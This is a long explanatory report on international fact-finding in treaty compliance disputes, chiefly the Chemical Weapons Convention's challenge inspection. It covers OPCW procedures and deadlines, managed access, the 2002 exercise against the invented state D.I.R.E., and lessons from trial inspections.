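# Challenge inspections and international fact-finding in disputes over treaty compliance

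## From accusation to established fact: the treaties, the bodies and the steps

When one state accuses another of breaking a treaty that both have joined, international fact-finding is the work of establishing what happened. Investigators visit sites, take samples, interview witnesses and read records, and then report to the treaty's members. Governments, not the investigators, decide whether the facts amount to a breach and what to do about it.

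The treaties on chemical and biological weapons have the most elaborate procedures of this kind. The Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection is the strongest on paper. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for international inspectors to search a site there at short notice. No state has ever requested one. States have instead used weaker procedures or created new ones for individual crises. Their choices are also relevant to advanced AI, since any agreement to limit its development would need a way to handle the same kind of accusation.

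### An accusation with an audience

When a treaty has only two members, an accusation is mostly a matter between them. The accuser has to satisfy itself that the other side cheated, and it can then stop complying too. The older law on chemical weapons worked much like this, even with many members. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, reads that agreement as a contract because its members "agree to be bound as between themselves". A state attacked with gas could respond with gas, and a state at war with a non-member had no obligations to it under the agreement. But under the later conventions on biological and chemical weapons, each member separately commits "never under any circumstances" to have these weapons, whatever other states do.

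A state that catches its neighbour making nerve agent cannot lawfully make its own in response. Most of its remaining options depend on other treaty members, who must vote for measures, join sanctions or at least not shield the accused. Few of them have first-hand knowledge of the case. The accuser's best evidence often comes from its national technical means, meaning its own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence. It may not want to reveal that evidence, and the other members have good reason to be wary of evidence from one side of a dispute. They are more likely to accept a finding from a body that belongs to all of them.

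In April 2018 a US-led coalition bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack in the town of Douma, before international inspectors had visited the scene. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead, and questions the choice of one of the targets. An inspection might well have failed to persuade Syria's allies, who later disputed the international findings about Douma, but it would have given uncommitted governments better evidence than the coalition's own claims.

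The members also have a common body to protect. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, sends inspectors into chemical plants and weapons stores in countries that distrust one another. Ralf Trapp, a chemist, advised the Convention's negotiators and then spent 13 years in the OPCW's secretariat. In *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), he writes that the OPCW's inspections depend on staff who take instructions from no government, legal immunities for inspectors, and methods that are scientifically sound and robust in the field. If one investigation is botched or looks partisan, the organisation could lose trust that it needs for its other work.

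The OPCW also needs its members' money. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported in November that the organisation was missing a quarter of its annual €83 million budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full. The new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operational activities would pause in December.

### The three treaties

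States signed the Geneva Protocol on 17 June 1925, and it entered into force on 8 February 1928. It bans the use of poison gas and bacteriological methods in war but leaves members free to develop and store both. Many governments reserved the right to retaliate when they joined, which in Trapp's view largely reduced the Protocol to a ban on first use. Most have since withdrawn those reservations. The Protocol had 146 members in April 2025, by Zanders's count, and most countries and legal scholars now think the ban binds every state as customary law. As a rule of warfare, it has no verification provisions, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). The UN General Assembly partly filled that gap in 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, when it set up the Secretary-General's Mechanism for investigating alleged use.

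The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. The BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025) counted 189 members in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...*. The unit is the treaty's only permanent body and has four staff positions. It supports meetings and collects members' annual reports on their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but it has no inspectors. Two articles deal with suspected breaches. Article V commits members to consult one another about any problem, and Article VI lets a member ask the UN Security Council to investigate an alleged breach.

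Attempts to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention have gone slowly. Negotiators worked on a legally binding protocol from the 1990s until the talks stopped in 2001. A working group took up verification again in 2023, and its last scheduled session opens on 7 December 2026. The group decides by consensus, and Iran and Russia have objected in recent sessions, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The same reports note that biological weapons never became as widespread as many commentators had feared, and give the Convention a good part of the credit. But because the Convention has no inspectors, there is no obvious way to pursue an accusation that a state has violated it.

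The Chemical Weapons Convention dates from 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy any they have, under international verification. All members sit in the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties, which is ultimately responsible for compliance. An Executive Council of 41 states handles compliance from day to day, and the professional staff, called the Technical Secretariat, includes a standing corps of inspectors. Members declare their weapons and relevant chemical plants. The inspectors check these declarations, and had made more than 7,000 site inspections by 2019.

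Checking declarations works less well against a state that leaves things out. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and the OPCW verified the destruction of its declared stockpile by the following year. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) recounts that President Bashar al-Assad still continued to use chemical weapons. In May 2026, some seventeen months after Assad's fall, the OPCW reported that its inspectors had found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (AFP, 2026) notes that the new authorities backed the search. A challenge inspection can in principle reach undeclared sites without a change of government, since a member may request one at any location.

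### Five steps

The procedures differ in many details, so this section describes each in the same order: who may start it, who may stop it, what access the investigators get, who writes the finding, and what happens after the finding.

On paper, starting an investigation is usually easy. Under *Article IX*, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces, any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention may request a challenge inspection in any other. The requesting state has to supply the information behind its concern and refrain from unfounded requests. It can also start by questioning the other state, directly or through the Executive Council. The other state must answer within ten days, and if the answer is inadequate, the Council may have experts examine the available data. The Secretary-General's Mechanism is open to any UN member that reports an alleged use of chemical or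 biological weapons. Only the host state can request a technical assistance visit, in which OPCW staff collect and analyse samples, so a victim state can request one on its own territory but not in the accused state.

A procedure's strength is probably better judged by who can stop it than by who can start it. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within hours of the request. A complaint to the Security Council under the Biological Weapons Convention leads to an investigation only if enough members vote for one and none of the five permanent members vetoes it. The OPCW's first fact-finding missions in Syria needed the consent of the Syrian government, which was the main suspect.

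Inspectors who are allowed into a country may still be kept out of a particular building. In a challenge inspection, the inspected state must provide access within the requested site, but it may protect installations and information unrelated to chemical weapons. Under this arrangement, known as managed access, the state can also propose an alternative to full access and negotiate the details with the team. If the state gives too little access, the inspectors put that in their report.

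The accused state will often attack the people who wrote the report, so it matters who they are. OPCW inspectors write the report of a challenge inspection. The requesting state may send an observer if the inspected state agrees, but the observer has no part in the findings. *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), explains that the mechanism is not a standing body. Its investigators therefore come from a roster of experts whom governments have nominated. Consultation under the Biological Weapons Convention provides no investigators.

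The steps after a challenge inspection are mostly political. The Executive Council considers whether a breach occurred and whether the requesting state abused its right. If the state did abuse it, it may have to bear some of the cost. The Conference can suspend a violator's rights and privileges, recommend collective measures, or refer grave cases to the General Assembly or the Security Council. Only the Security Council can authorise force. Trapp wrote in 2019 that members had never used the Convention's sanctions article, despite confirmed attacks in Syria. Members later took away Syria's voting rights, which the OPCW restored in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

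### From a legal question to a laboratory question

Whether a state broke the Convention is a legal and political question that no chemist can answer. In Trapp's account, fact-finding begins by translating it into technical questions. He sets three requirements for this translation: the technical result must bear directly and unambiguously on the original question, the method must be generally accepted and reproducible, with a known margin of error, and there must be agreed criteria for interpreting the result in legal and political terms.

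Suppose a government is accused of firing sarin, a nerve agent, at a village. Investigators can test soil from the crater for sarin or the compounds it leaves as it decays, test survivors' blood for signs of exposure, and check whether fragments on the ground fit the witnesses' accounts. The OPCW sends such samples to designated laboratories, which it accredits and regularly tests, and documents who held each sample from collection to analysis, a record called the chain of custody. A positive result shows that sarin was there, but the members still have to decide what that means for the treaty.

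Turning an accusation into an established fact is easier for some weapons than for others. Inspectors can count missiles, which are few and large. Chemicals are harder because the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon largely by purpose. A toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds it in types and quantities that fit that use. Chlorine, for example, is lawful at a waterworks but is a chemical weapon when put in a bomb. Inspectors can report how much of a substance they found, and with what equipment and paperwork, but they can't measure intent, so someone else has to infer what the substance was for. Trapp compares most chemical verification to risk assessment and spot checks, in contrast to the strict accountancy of nuclear safeguards.

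Attribution, or identifying who was responsible, is a further step. Until 2018 the OPCW could say only whether an attack had taken place. In June of that year its members voted by 82 to 24 to have the Secretariat investigate responsibility for attacks in Syria. The resulting team reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine on the village of Lataminah in March 2017, as AFP's *Western powers seek condemnation of Syria over sarin attacks* (2020) relates. Some members regard the 2018 decision as a disguised amendment of the treaty, but the team only gathers and reports information. The Council and the Conference still decide on responsibility and consequences, and the OPCW has no mandate to act as a tribunal.

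Even when the facts and the culprit are known, it can be unclear whether a state has breached the treaty. Trapp imagines a citizen of a member state who uses a chemical weapon while fighting for insurgents abroad. His government may have failed to outlaw such acts or to enforce the law, or it may have been unable to reach him. The Convention does not distinguish between these possibilities, and it is vague about who should. During the negotiations, some governments wanted each state to judge compliance for itself, while others expected the Executive Council to do it. Trapp infers from the voting rules that the Council has the power to judge compliance.

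In practice, fact-finding and attribution overlap. If investigators find that gas cylinders fell from aircraft in a war where only one side flies, they have nearly identified the culprit, even if they call their report fact-finding. Syria and Russia disputed that finding in the Douma case. Separating facts from judgement gives investigators some protection, but an accused government can still treat an awkward fact as a verdict.

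States have used the available procedures very unevenly. The table includes one body from the laws of war, the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, which inquires into serious violations in armed conflict.

| Procedure | What starts it | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification, Chemical Weapons Convention | A member's question, put directly or through the Executive Council | Often, mainly between states directly |
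| Challenge inspection, same treaty | Any member's request, unless three quarters of the Council vote to stop it | Never |
| Investigation of alleged use, same treaty | Request by a member under attack or threat, or a challenge request | Never, as of Trapp's 2019 review |
| Technical assistance visit | Request by the host state | Several times, including after the Skripal and Navalny poisonings |
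| Special investigative bodies for Syria | OPCW director-general with Syrian consent (2014), Security Council (2015), Conference vote (2018) | Four bodies, one conflict |
| Formal consultation, Biological Weapons Convention, Article V | Any member's request | Twice: Cuba 1997, Russia 2022 |
| Complaint to the Security Council, same treaty, Article VI | Any member's complaint | Once: Russia 2022 |
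| UN Secretary-General's Mechanism | Report by any UN member | Several times, most recently in Syria in 2013 |
| International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission | Request by a state that accepts its competence, or agreement of those involved | First in 2017, in eastern Ukraine |

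## Requesting a chemical weapons challenge inspection: the vote and the clock

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a member that suspects another of cheating can try several milder steps before requesting a challenge inspection. None of these steps is compulsory, and a state that has started on them can still request a challenge inspection at any point.

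### Asking for an explanation

The mildest step is a direct question from one government to another. The second government must reply within ten days with enough information to settle the doubt and an explanation of how that information does so. The two governments can also arrange an inspection between themselves.

A state that would rather involve the OPCW can send its question through the Executive Council. The Council forwards the question within 24 hours, the accused state has ten days to answer, and the Council passes the answer back within another 24 hours, so one round takes up to 12 days. If the answer seems inadequate, the asking state can demand a second round. At this stage the Council may also call in experts, normally from the Technical Secretariat, who write a factual report but have no right under Article IX to visit any site. A state that is still unsatisfied can request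 a special session of the Council. If 60 days have passed since its first request, or if the matter is urgent, it can also request a special session of the Conference, where every member has a seat. Both bodies can recommend measures.

Members have used the Council route twice in the past two years. In July 2025 the Council noted requests from Mauritania, Chad and Benin for clarification from Sudan, and Sudan's answers. The matter was still on the Council's agenda in March 2026, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026). In its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the UK government said it remained concerned about reports of chemical weapons use in Sudan and called on the Sudanese government to release the findings of its own investigation.

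The second case concerned Russia. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom submitted a joint request on 5 March 2026, and the Council's chairperson forwarded it the same day. Russia replied on 13 March, within the ten-day limit, but as in the first case, the accused state's reply did not close the matter. On 4 May, 60 days after the request, France wrote to the Council about the request and the reply, as the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)* (2026) shows.

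In May 2002, 28 experts from eight countries met in Washington to work through an imaginary challenge inspection. One question that came up was whether a state that suspects a serious violation should seek clarification before requesting an inspection. Tucker (2002) edited the proceedings, *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. States have no legal obligation to seek clarification, since the treaty says only that they "should" try to clarify matters first. But many governments would take a challenge request without any private talks beforehand as a "slap in the face". *The CWC challenge inspection scheme*, an article in the Michigan Journal of International Law, says that such a request "insinuates suspicion".

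On the other hand, asking a question first warns the accused state. If it is guilty, it has ten days to move whatever it is hiding before it must answer. The experts recommended private talks for minor concerns and a direct request for an inspection where a state has evidence of something like weapons production. That seems sensible, but a government often cannot tell how serious a case is until someone has looked at the site.

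### What a request must contain

The idea of an inspection that the accused state cannot refuse came from the United States. In 1984 Vice President George Bush went to Geneva to present a draft treaty that included such inspections, at any time and in any place. Smithson writes in *Still Rudderless* that the proposal shocked other governments, because until then states had monitored arms control agreements only by national technical means. The United States and the Soviet Union did not begin even routine inspections of each other until mid-1988, under a treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

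The final Chemical Weapons Convention kept the central idea, but its detailed rules give the inspected state several days before it has to let inspectors into the site.

Only a member state can request a challenge inspection, so the OPCW's own staff may read credible reports of an attack and be unable to act on them. The director-general reminded the Council of this in October 2025, while describing a growing number of allegations of chemical weapons use around the world (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*, 2025).

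The requesting state sends its request to the Executive Council and the director-general at the same time. The request must contain at least:

- the state to be inspected, and the host state if the site lies on another country's territory
- the point of entry, meaning the airport or other place where the inspectors will enter the country
- the size and type of the site
- the concern itself: the treaty provisions involved, the nature and circumstances of the suspected breach, and the information behind the suspicion
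- the name of the requesting state's observer.

The treaty sets no standard of proof. A "concern" is enough, and the experts in 2002 thought a request could fall far short of an airtight case and need not reveal its sources. A requesting state has good reason to be discreet, because Council members report what they hear to their governments, where secrets tend to leak. This makes press reports and other public information useful. But the inspectors need fairly precise information to know where to look, and the experts expected the requesting state or its observer to give it to them privately.

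The list does not include the site's location. The requesting state can withhold it until shortly before the inspectors travel, and Tucker advises doing so to keep some element of surprise, so the Council may have to decide on a request without knowing which site it concerns.

The director-general acknowledges the request within an hour, checks that it is complete and helps the requesting state fill any gaps. Before filing the request, the state can also ask whether the Secretariat can act on it immediately.

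### Twelve hours to stop it

The Council has 12 hours after receiving the request to stop the inspection. It may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty, and only by a three-quarters majority of all its members. With 41 members, that takes 31 votes. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state may take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, 39 members remain, and the inspection goes ahead if nine of them vote against stopping it, abstain or are absent.

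Under this blocking rule, an absent ambassador has the same effect as one who supports the inspection. In 2002, many of the Council's representatives worked from Brussels, not The Hague, and the workshop's experts doubted that the Secretariat could gather them in time or that their governments could send instructions fast enough. If an inspection needed 31 votes to go ahead, these problems would defeat the request. Under the existing rule, the experts thought a vote to block an inspection was extremely unlikely to succeed. The Secretariat doesn't wait for the result, because the Council's deliberations are not allowed to delay the inspection.

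This gives the requesting state a good deal of security before the inspection but less afterwards. Once the Council has the final report, it can still decide that the state abused its right. Tucker puts the required majority at two thirds, lower than the majority needed to stop the inspection.

### Five days before access

Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the timetable. At least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive at the point of entry, the director-general must tell the inspected state which site they want to see. Most later deadlines run from their arrival. The last column of the table below adds up the times for a team that arrives after the minimum notice to inspect a site the state never declared.

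| Stage | Deadline | Hours since notice |
|---|---|---|
| Team arrives at the point of entry | At least 12 hours after notice | 12 |
| Inspected state starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after arrival | 24 |
| Inspected state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another | 24 hours after arrival | 36 |
| Team reaches the perimeter | 36 hours after arrival | 48 |
| Team gets access inside the requested perimeter | 108 hours after arrival | 120 |
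| Inspection ends, unless the inspected state agrees to extend it | 84 hours after access | 204 |

Much of this time is for negotiating the perimeter of the site. The requesting state draws a perimeter at least ten metres outside any building. The inspected state can accept it or propose a larger one, which must contain the whole of the requested area. It might want a larger perimeter to keep inspectors away from sensitive buildings while they wait outside, or to give itself more places to hide things.

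If the two sides can't agree on a line at the airport, the inspected state must still bring the team to its proposed line within 36 hours of arrival. If they still haven't agreed after up to 72 more hours of negotiation there, the inspected state's line becomes final. Together the two periods make 108 hours, which is also the deadline for access.

With the minimum notice, a state can lawfully keep inspectors out for 120 hours, or five days, after it learns which site they want to see. Slow travel can make the wait longer, because the treaty sets no maximum period of notice and requires only that the team arrive in the minimum time possible. A declared chemical plant or weapons store must open sooner, after roughly 39 hours: 12 of notice, up to 24 to bring the team to the perimeter, and no more than three for a briefing and a discussion of the inspection plan. The five-day wait applies to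 undeclared sites, which challenge inspections mainly exist to reach.

A guilty state will care most about how long it can move things unseen. For the first 24 hours after notice, nobody has to record what leaves the site. The inspected state must then start recording departing vehicles, but the OPCW considered this self-monitoring "utterly lacking in credibility", according to Tucker. The inspectors take over when they reach the perimeter, which may be 48 hours after notice. They can then check vehicles leaving the site, within limits, but not people or private cars. They can also take air, soil and wipe samples in a band up to 50 metres wide around the site.

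So a state has up to two days with no outside observers at the gates, and up to three more with inspectors watching from outside. That is plenty of time to drive away documents or a few drums of chemicals, but probably not enough to dismantle a production line and remove every trace of it, at least without the requesting state's satellites detecting the work.

Governments disagree about whether they are entitled to use all 108 hours. The treaty requires access "as soon as possible" and in any case by that time, which reads like an outer limit. The US Department of Defense nevertheless considered the whole period an absolute right in 2002, a position Tucker calls controversial. Some of the delay may be legitimate, since officials may have to find out who owns a plant, obtain a usable map, and put away commercial or military secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

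Inspectors in the United States may also need a warrant. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) escorts them at private sites. BIS's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)* gives a facility four hours to consent to a challenge inspection. If it does not consent, BIS helps the Justice Department seek a criminal warrant, so the United States, which first proposed inspections with no right of refusal, now has its own reasons to value the waiting time.

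Once inside, the inspectors have up to 84 consecutive hours. They send the director-general a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their headquarters. The inspected state receives a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection and can ask the Secretariat to leave out confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The Secretariat decides which changes to accept. The final report is due within 30 days of the end of the inspection and goes to every member. The Secretariat keeps the detailed evidence in a protected appendix.

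All this can take less than six weeks from the original notice. The Council must then review the report as soon as it arrives, but the treaty sets no deadline for reaching a conclusion.

### The request against D.I.R.E.

The 2002 workshop applied these rules to an invented country, the Democratic Independent Republic of Erehwon, or D.I.R.E., which had joined the Convention and declared no chemical weapons. In the scenario, the United States suspects the Chamberlain Facility, an undeclared chemical complex of about 700 acres. An American paediatrician who worked in the country met a man from Chamberlain who said a plant there was making gas warfare agents. In an intercepted telephone call, two plant managers argue about a shortage of chemicals, including a nerve agent ingredient, for a defence ministry order. Infrared images show unusual activity at night.

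None of this is proof, and the United States does not share all of it. The inspectors' written mandate mentions photographs and a report by a US citizen, but not the telephone call.

The director-general receives the request at 7:45 a.m. on Monday 1 July, which gives the Council until 7:45 that evening to block the inspection. The Council meets at 1 p.m., but too few members want to block it, so the preparations continue.

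The Secretariat's first difficulty is finding seats on a plane. It wants to send 30 inspectors, and most of its 200 inspectors are free because budget shortfalls have reduced the number of routine inspections. However, only two airlines fly from Amsterdam to D.I.R.E. each day, and each can take only ten passengers per flight for the next five days. No charter or military aircraft is available for a week. The other difficulty is money, because the OPCW has no separate fund for challenge inspections. This one will mean fewer routine inspections at chemical plants later in the year.

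The shortage of flights reflected the OPCW's actual situation. While negotiating the treaty and preparing for its entry into force, governments had discussed buying aircraft for the organisation but decided that they cost too much. The Secretariat had looked into chartering planes from the UN World Food Programme and found that too expensive as well. An unscheduled flight also needs visas for its crew and permission from each country on its route. Commercial flights were usually the quickest and cheapest way to travel.

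Transport was still a weak point 23 years later. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) lists obligations that many of the 193 members had not met by 31 May 2025. For instance, 51 had not designated a point of entry, only 51 had provided a permanent clearance number for unscheduled aircraft, and 107 had supplied no information about radio frequencies for the inspectors. The Secretariat asked members for agreements on short-notice air transport.

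The Secretariat says it has nevertheless stayed ready. It trains inspectors for challenge inspections every year, and in May 2025 it took 13 of them to Slovakia to practise complex scenarios with live chemical agents. But no inspector can have learned from a real challenge inspection, and inspectors generally serve no more than seven years, a limit the OPCW has recently relaxed by rehiring some.

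Deutsch reported in November 2026 that the OPCW might have to pause destroying banned munitions in Syria for lack of money, so a challenge inspection now would have to compete with that work for funds. The experts in 2002 did not think cost should decide whether a state requests an inspection. They thought members would have to find the money, perhaps by setting up a contingency fund in advance.

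In the scenario, the Secretariat splits the team because there are not enough seats. At 4 a.m. on 2 July the director-general tells D.I.R.E. which site the inspectors want to see and announces an advance party of four. They land with the American observer at 5 p.m., forty minutes late. The other 26 inspectors follow the next day on three flights, one of which carries all the equipment, about six tonnes.

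The experts supported an advance party but wanted it to have enough people to watch every entrance to the site, plus one. Chamberlain has four gates, so by that measure the party needs five people and is one short.

D.I.R.E.'s officials are hospitable and slow. They put the inspectors on the third floor of the airport hotel and the observer on the fifth, and don't let the inspectors and observer visit each other's rooms. At 9 a.m. on 3 July, the officials propose a larger perimeter. An hour later the Secretariat accepts it with one change, moving the line from one bank of a river to the other. The advance party now wants to leave for Chamberlain, but the officials refuse to let it go until the rest of the team has landed and they have examined the equipment.

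That takes until 9 p.m., when they also accept the change to the perimeter. The whole team then drives for five hours and reaches the area around the site at 2 a.m. on 4 July, 33 hours after the advance party landed and within the 36-hour limit.

After a briefing that ends at 5 a.m., a D.I.R.E. official tells the team leader that the inspectors may begin work inside the perimeter at 5 a.m. on 7 July. That is exactly 108 hours after the advance party landed, 121 hours after D.I.R.E. learned which site was involved, and almost six days after the American request. The two sides have already agreed on the perimeter, so they no longer need the time the treaty sets aside for negotiating it. D.I.R.E. has met every numerical deadline, though the team leader could reasonably object that this isn't access "as soon as possible". For the next three days, the inspectors can only monitor the site from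 outside.

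## Inside the fence: managed access and what trial inspections showed

Once inside the Chamberlain Facility, the inspectors have to find out whether the plant makes nerve agent without learning D.I.R.E.'s legitimate secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves the two sides to negotiate most of the access, building by building and file by file.

### The line and the gates

The inspectors and the inspected state first negotiate the perimeter. When the state proposes a larger one than the inspectors requested, they usually can't tell whether it wants to protect secrets or hide evidence. A larger site makes their search much harder if they don't already know which building matters. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets only soft limits on the state's proposal, which should meet at least two of three conditions: the area is not significantly larger than the one requested, the proposed perimeter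 runs a short and even distance from the requested one, and part of the requested perimeter is visible from the proposed one. Because the state's perimeter prevails if the talks fail, the inspectors mostly have to decide whether negotiating for a smaller search area is worth the delay.

Inspectors may use satellite positioning to check that their hosts have brought them to the right place. But the OPCW's *Background Paper on the Conduct of Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) reports that GPS receivers were the equipment that states most often refused to let in at the border during routine inspections. Those states offered other ways to confirm the location.

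The exemption for private cars leaves a gap in exit monitoring. During a trial inspection at a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left the site at a shift change. The inspectors couldn't check them all, so they concentrated on tankers and on large trucks carrying drums. That was sensible if they were looking for chemicals, but a manager at a plant violating the treaty could still have driven home with the production logs. Even when the vehicle is a truck, the inspected state can refuse a full search if it makes a reasonable effort to show in some other way that the cargo is irrelevant. Exit monitoring is therefore more useful for keeping bulk chemicals and machinery on the site than documents.

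### The opening briefing

Before the search begins, the inspected state must brief the team on safety and logistics, hand over a scale map showing every structure, and explain which staff and records are available. According to Tucker, a briefing generally takes about three hours and often includes a drive through the plant that follows production from raw materials to finished goods. The hosts can explain anything that might look suspicious, such as one-ton containers of chlorine. Chemical companies gave some of the best briefings during routine inspections, while some of the worst came from US military sites during practice challenge inspections, where the hosts tended to reveal as little as possible.

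In the D.I.R.E. scenario, the briefing contains a possible innocent explanation for the night-time activity in the American infrared images. Most of Chamberlain works from 6 a.m. to 7 p.m., but its waste-treatment plant runs all night. The inspectors can check this explanation, for instance by comparing the overtime sheets with the dates of the images.

After the briefing, the inspectors must give the inspected state a plan naming the areas they want to enter. This helps the state prepare for the inspection, but also gives it a chance to hide evidence of a violation. Experts at the 2002 workshop suggested naming specific buildings only for the first day and keeping the rest of the plan general.

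### Covers, closed doors and random rooms

The treaty gives examples of what an inspected state may do to protect its secrets under managed access:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover displays, stores and equipment
- log off computers
- restrict sample analysis to whether chemicals on the treaty's lists, or their breakdown products, are present
- ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings or rooms
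- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

Despite these protections, the inspected state must allow as much access as it can, subject to its constitutional rules on property and searches, and it may not use national security to conceal a violation. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in other ways. For example, the hosts might lift part of the cover on a machine that is secret but harmless. At a pilot plant with a valuable new process, one inspector might walk through while the rest of the team waits at the door.

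The workshop's experts thought managed access had limits. It mainly benefits the inspected state, and inspectors grow suspicious when a host asks for a lot of it. The experts also thought that a state could use a protective measure only if the inspectors agreed. But the treaty describes such measures as a right, so a determined host could probably insist on them. The inspectors would then have to report what they had not seen.

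Random selection is easy to misuse. On the third day at Chamberlain, D.I.R.E. lets the inspectors into five of the 15 rooms in a research laboratory, chosen at random by room number. All five are empty and dimly lit. On the way out, the team leader notices what looks like a high-security area down a hallway and asks to see it, but the officials refuse because it was not randomly selected.

If one of the 15 rooms held a secret weapons laboratory, a random choice of five would miss it two times out of three. Random selection works better for a row of identical storage bunkers. If five of 15 bunkers held illegal shells, a random check of five would miss all of them only about one time in twelve. Several of the experts thought the inspectors should first have walked through the whole laboratory building with the doors open and then picked five rooms to search closely.

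### People and papers

The workshop expected two groups of inspectors to conduct interviews in parallel, starting with plant and laboratory managers. The OPCW's Technical Secretariat prefers not to supply questions in advance. People may say more in casual conversation than in a high-stakes formal interview. At Chamberlain, D.I.R.E. has told all the workers except the site manager to stay at home, supposedly to give the inspectors more freedom. This makes the gates easier to watch, but it leaves the inspectors almost nobody to talk to, and they lose time looking for keys.

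Other inspectors audit the paperwork, including production records, log books, purchase orders and invoices. They check whether the records fit the site's stated purpose and look for new leads. A plant that makes only farm chemicals should be able to account for every delivery of an ingredient that can also be used to make nerve agents.

The experts found that inspectors could search a hard disk only as far as their own skills allowed, because the OPCW did not recruit specialists in forensic computing. The host could also limit their access to computer records. Training since then has only partly addressed the skills gap. The OPCW reported in July 2023 that 13 staff, four of them inspectors, had taken a course in online open-source investigation that February. Nine inspectors attended a forensic awareness course in December 2023, but the OPCW's summary mentions physical traces, photography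 and decontamination, not computers.

Language was another weakness. During a mock inspection in Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about three quarters of what they heard, so they could miss an odd detail even when they followed most of a conversation. The experts advised against relying entirely on the inspected state's interpreters, but adding outside linguists to a team is slow under the treaty's approval procedure. They suggested having contractors translate documents and recordings remotely.

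### Five to seven samples

The inspectors bring a gas chromatograph and mass spectrometer, which separates the compounds in a sample and identifies each by comparing its pattern with a reference library. Unpacking, calibrating and testing the equipment takes four to six hours. The Secretariat estimated in 2002 that a team could collect and analyse at most two soil or wipe samples, two or three liquid samples and one or two waste water samples. To have results before they leave, the inspectors need to collect the samples within the first 36 hours of access, at least 48 hours before it ends.

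The hosts may also ask for "blinding" software, which hides part of the result to protect trade secrets. At the strictest setting, the chemist learns that something matches a listed chemical but not which one. Tucker's experts complained that the chemist then can't tell whether the match is full or partial, or whether the machine is working properly. Blinding can also hurt an innocent host, since the OPCW warned in 2003 that a search limited to its own small library gives less certain results and, in rare cases, a false positive. The software also ignores chemicals not on the treaty's lists, so it would miss a newly invented agent. The experts recommended that inspectors offer to run every analysis in front of the hosts rather than use blinding software.

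Outside laboratories can do more, but they take longer. In one trial, a sample sat at the host country's point of entry for more than 15 months. In early 2003 the Secretariat tested a new procedure in which its own staff accompanied samples to and from two designated laboratories, but the whole cycle still took longer than the 20 days it had hoped for. The draft report is also due within 20 days, so such a delay could leave it without its most important evidence.

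### Practice on innocent sites

Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States had all held trial challenge inspections by 2002. Most of the inspections used small teams, but at least two teams were much larger than the ten or so inspectors that Tucker reports for all of them. The OPCW's list includes a military field exercise at Wassenaar in the Netherlands in 1999 with 42 inspectors, and another Dutch exercise, held with the British at Coevorden a few months after the workshop, had 29. OPCW inspectors joined British exercises at two air force bases, an artillery school, a naval air base and a storage depot, with ten at the first exercise and no more than three at any of the others.

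Team size matters because the OPCW expected to send up to 50 people to a real challenge inspection. The workshop planned for the team to work around the clock, with each inspector spending eight hours a day on active inspection, eight on reports and support, and eight resting. A team of 30 would have about ten people actively inspecting at any time. Watching the gates and important buildings could take six to twelve people, and Chamberlain has about 50 structures.

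The British exercises at government sites produced the most detailed lessons. John Walker, an arms control official at the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, told the workshop that hosts can allow some form of access to any building, however sensitive. The access has limits, and the site needs careful preparation. This is encouraging for inspections of other secretive sites, such as data centres. Walker also advised hosts to find the right answer to a question before replying, and to be as open as possible where they had no secrets to protect. But when hosts seemed too eager to help, inspectors suspected that someone was steering them.

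Walker advised inspectors to visit the areas of concern first, follow paper trails, look for anomalies and ask the hosts to explain them. Walker also advised against letting the use of instruments dominate the mission.

The British government ran these exercises largely to learn how to protect its own secrets, and it had no illegal weapons programme to hide at the sites. The results suggest that an honest state can open a military base without giving away many secrets, but they can't show how often inspectors would catch a state that had spent years preparing to deceive them.

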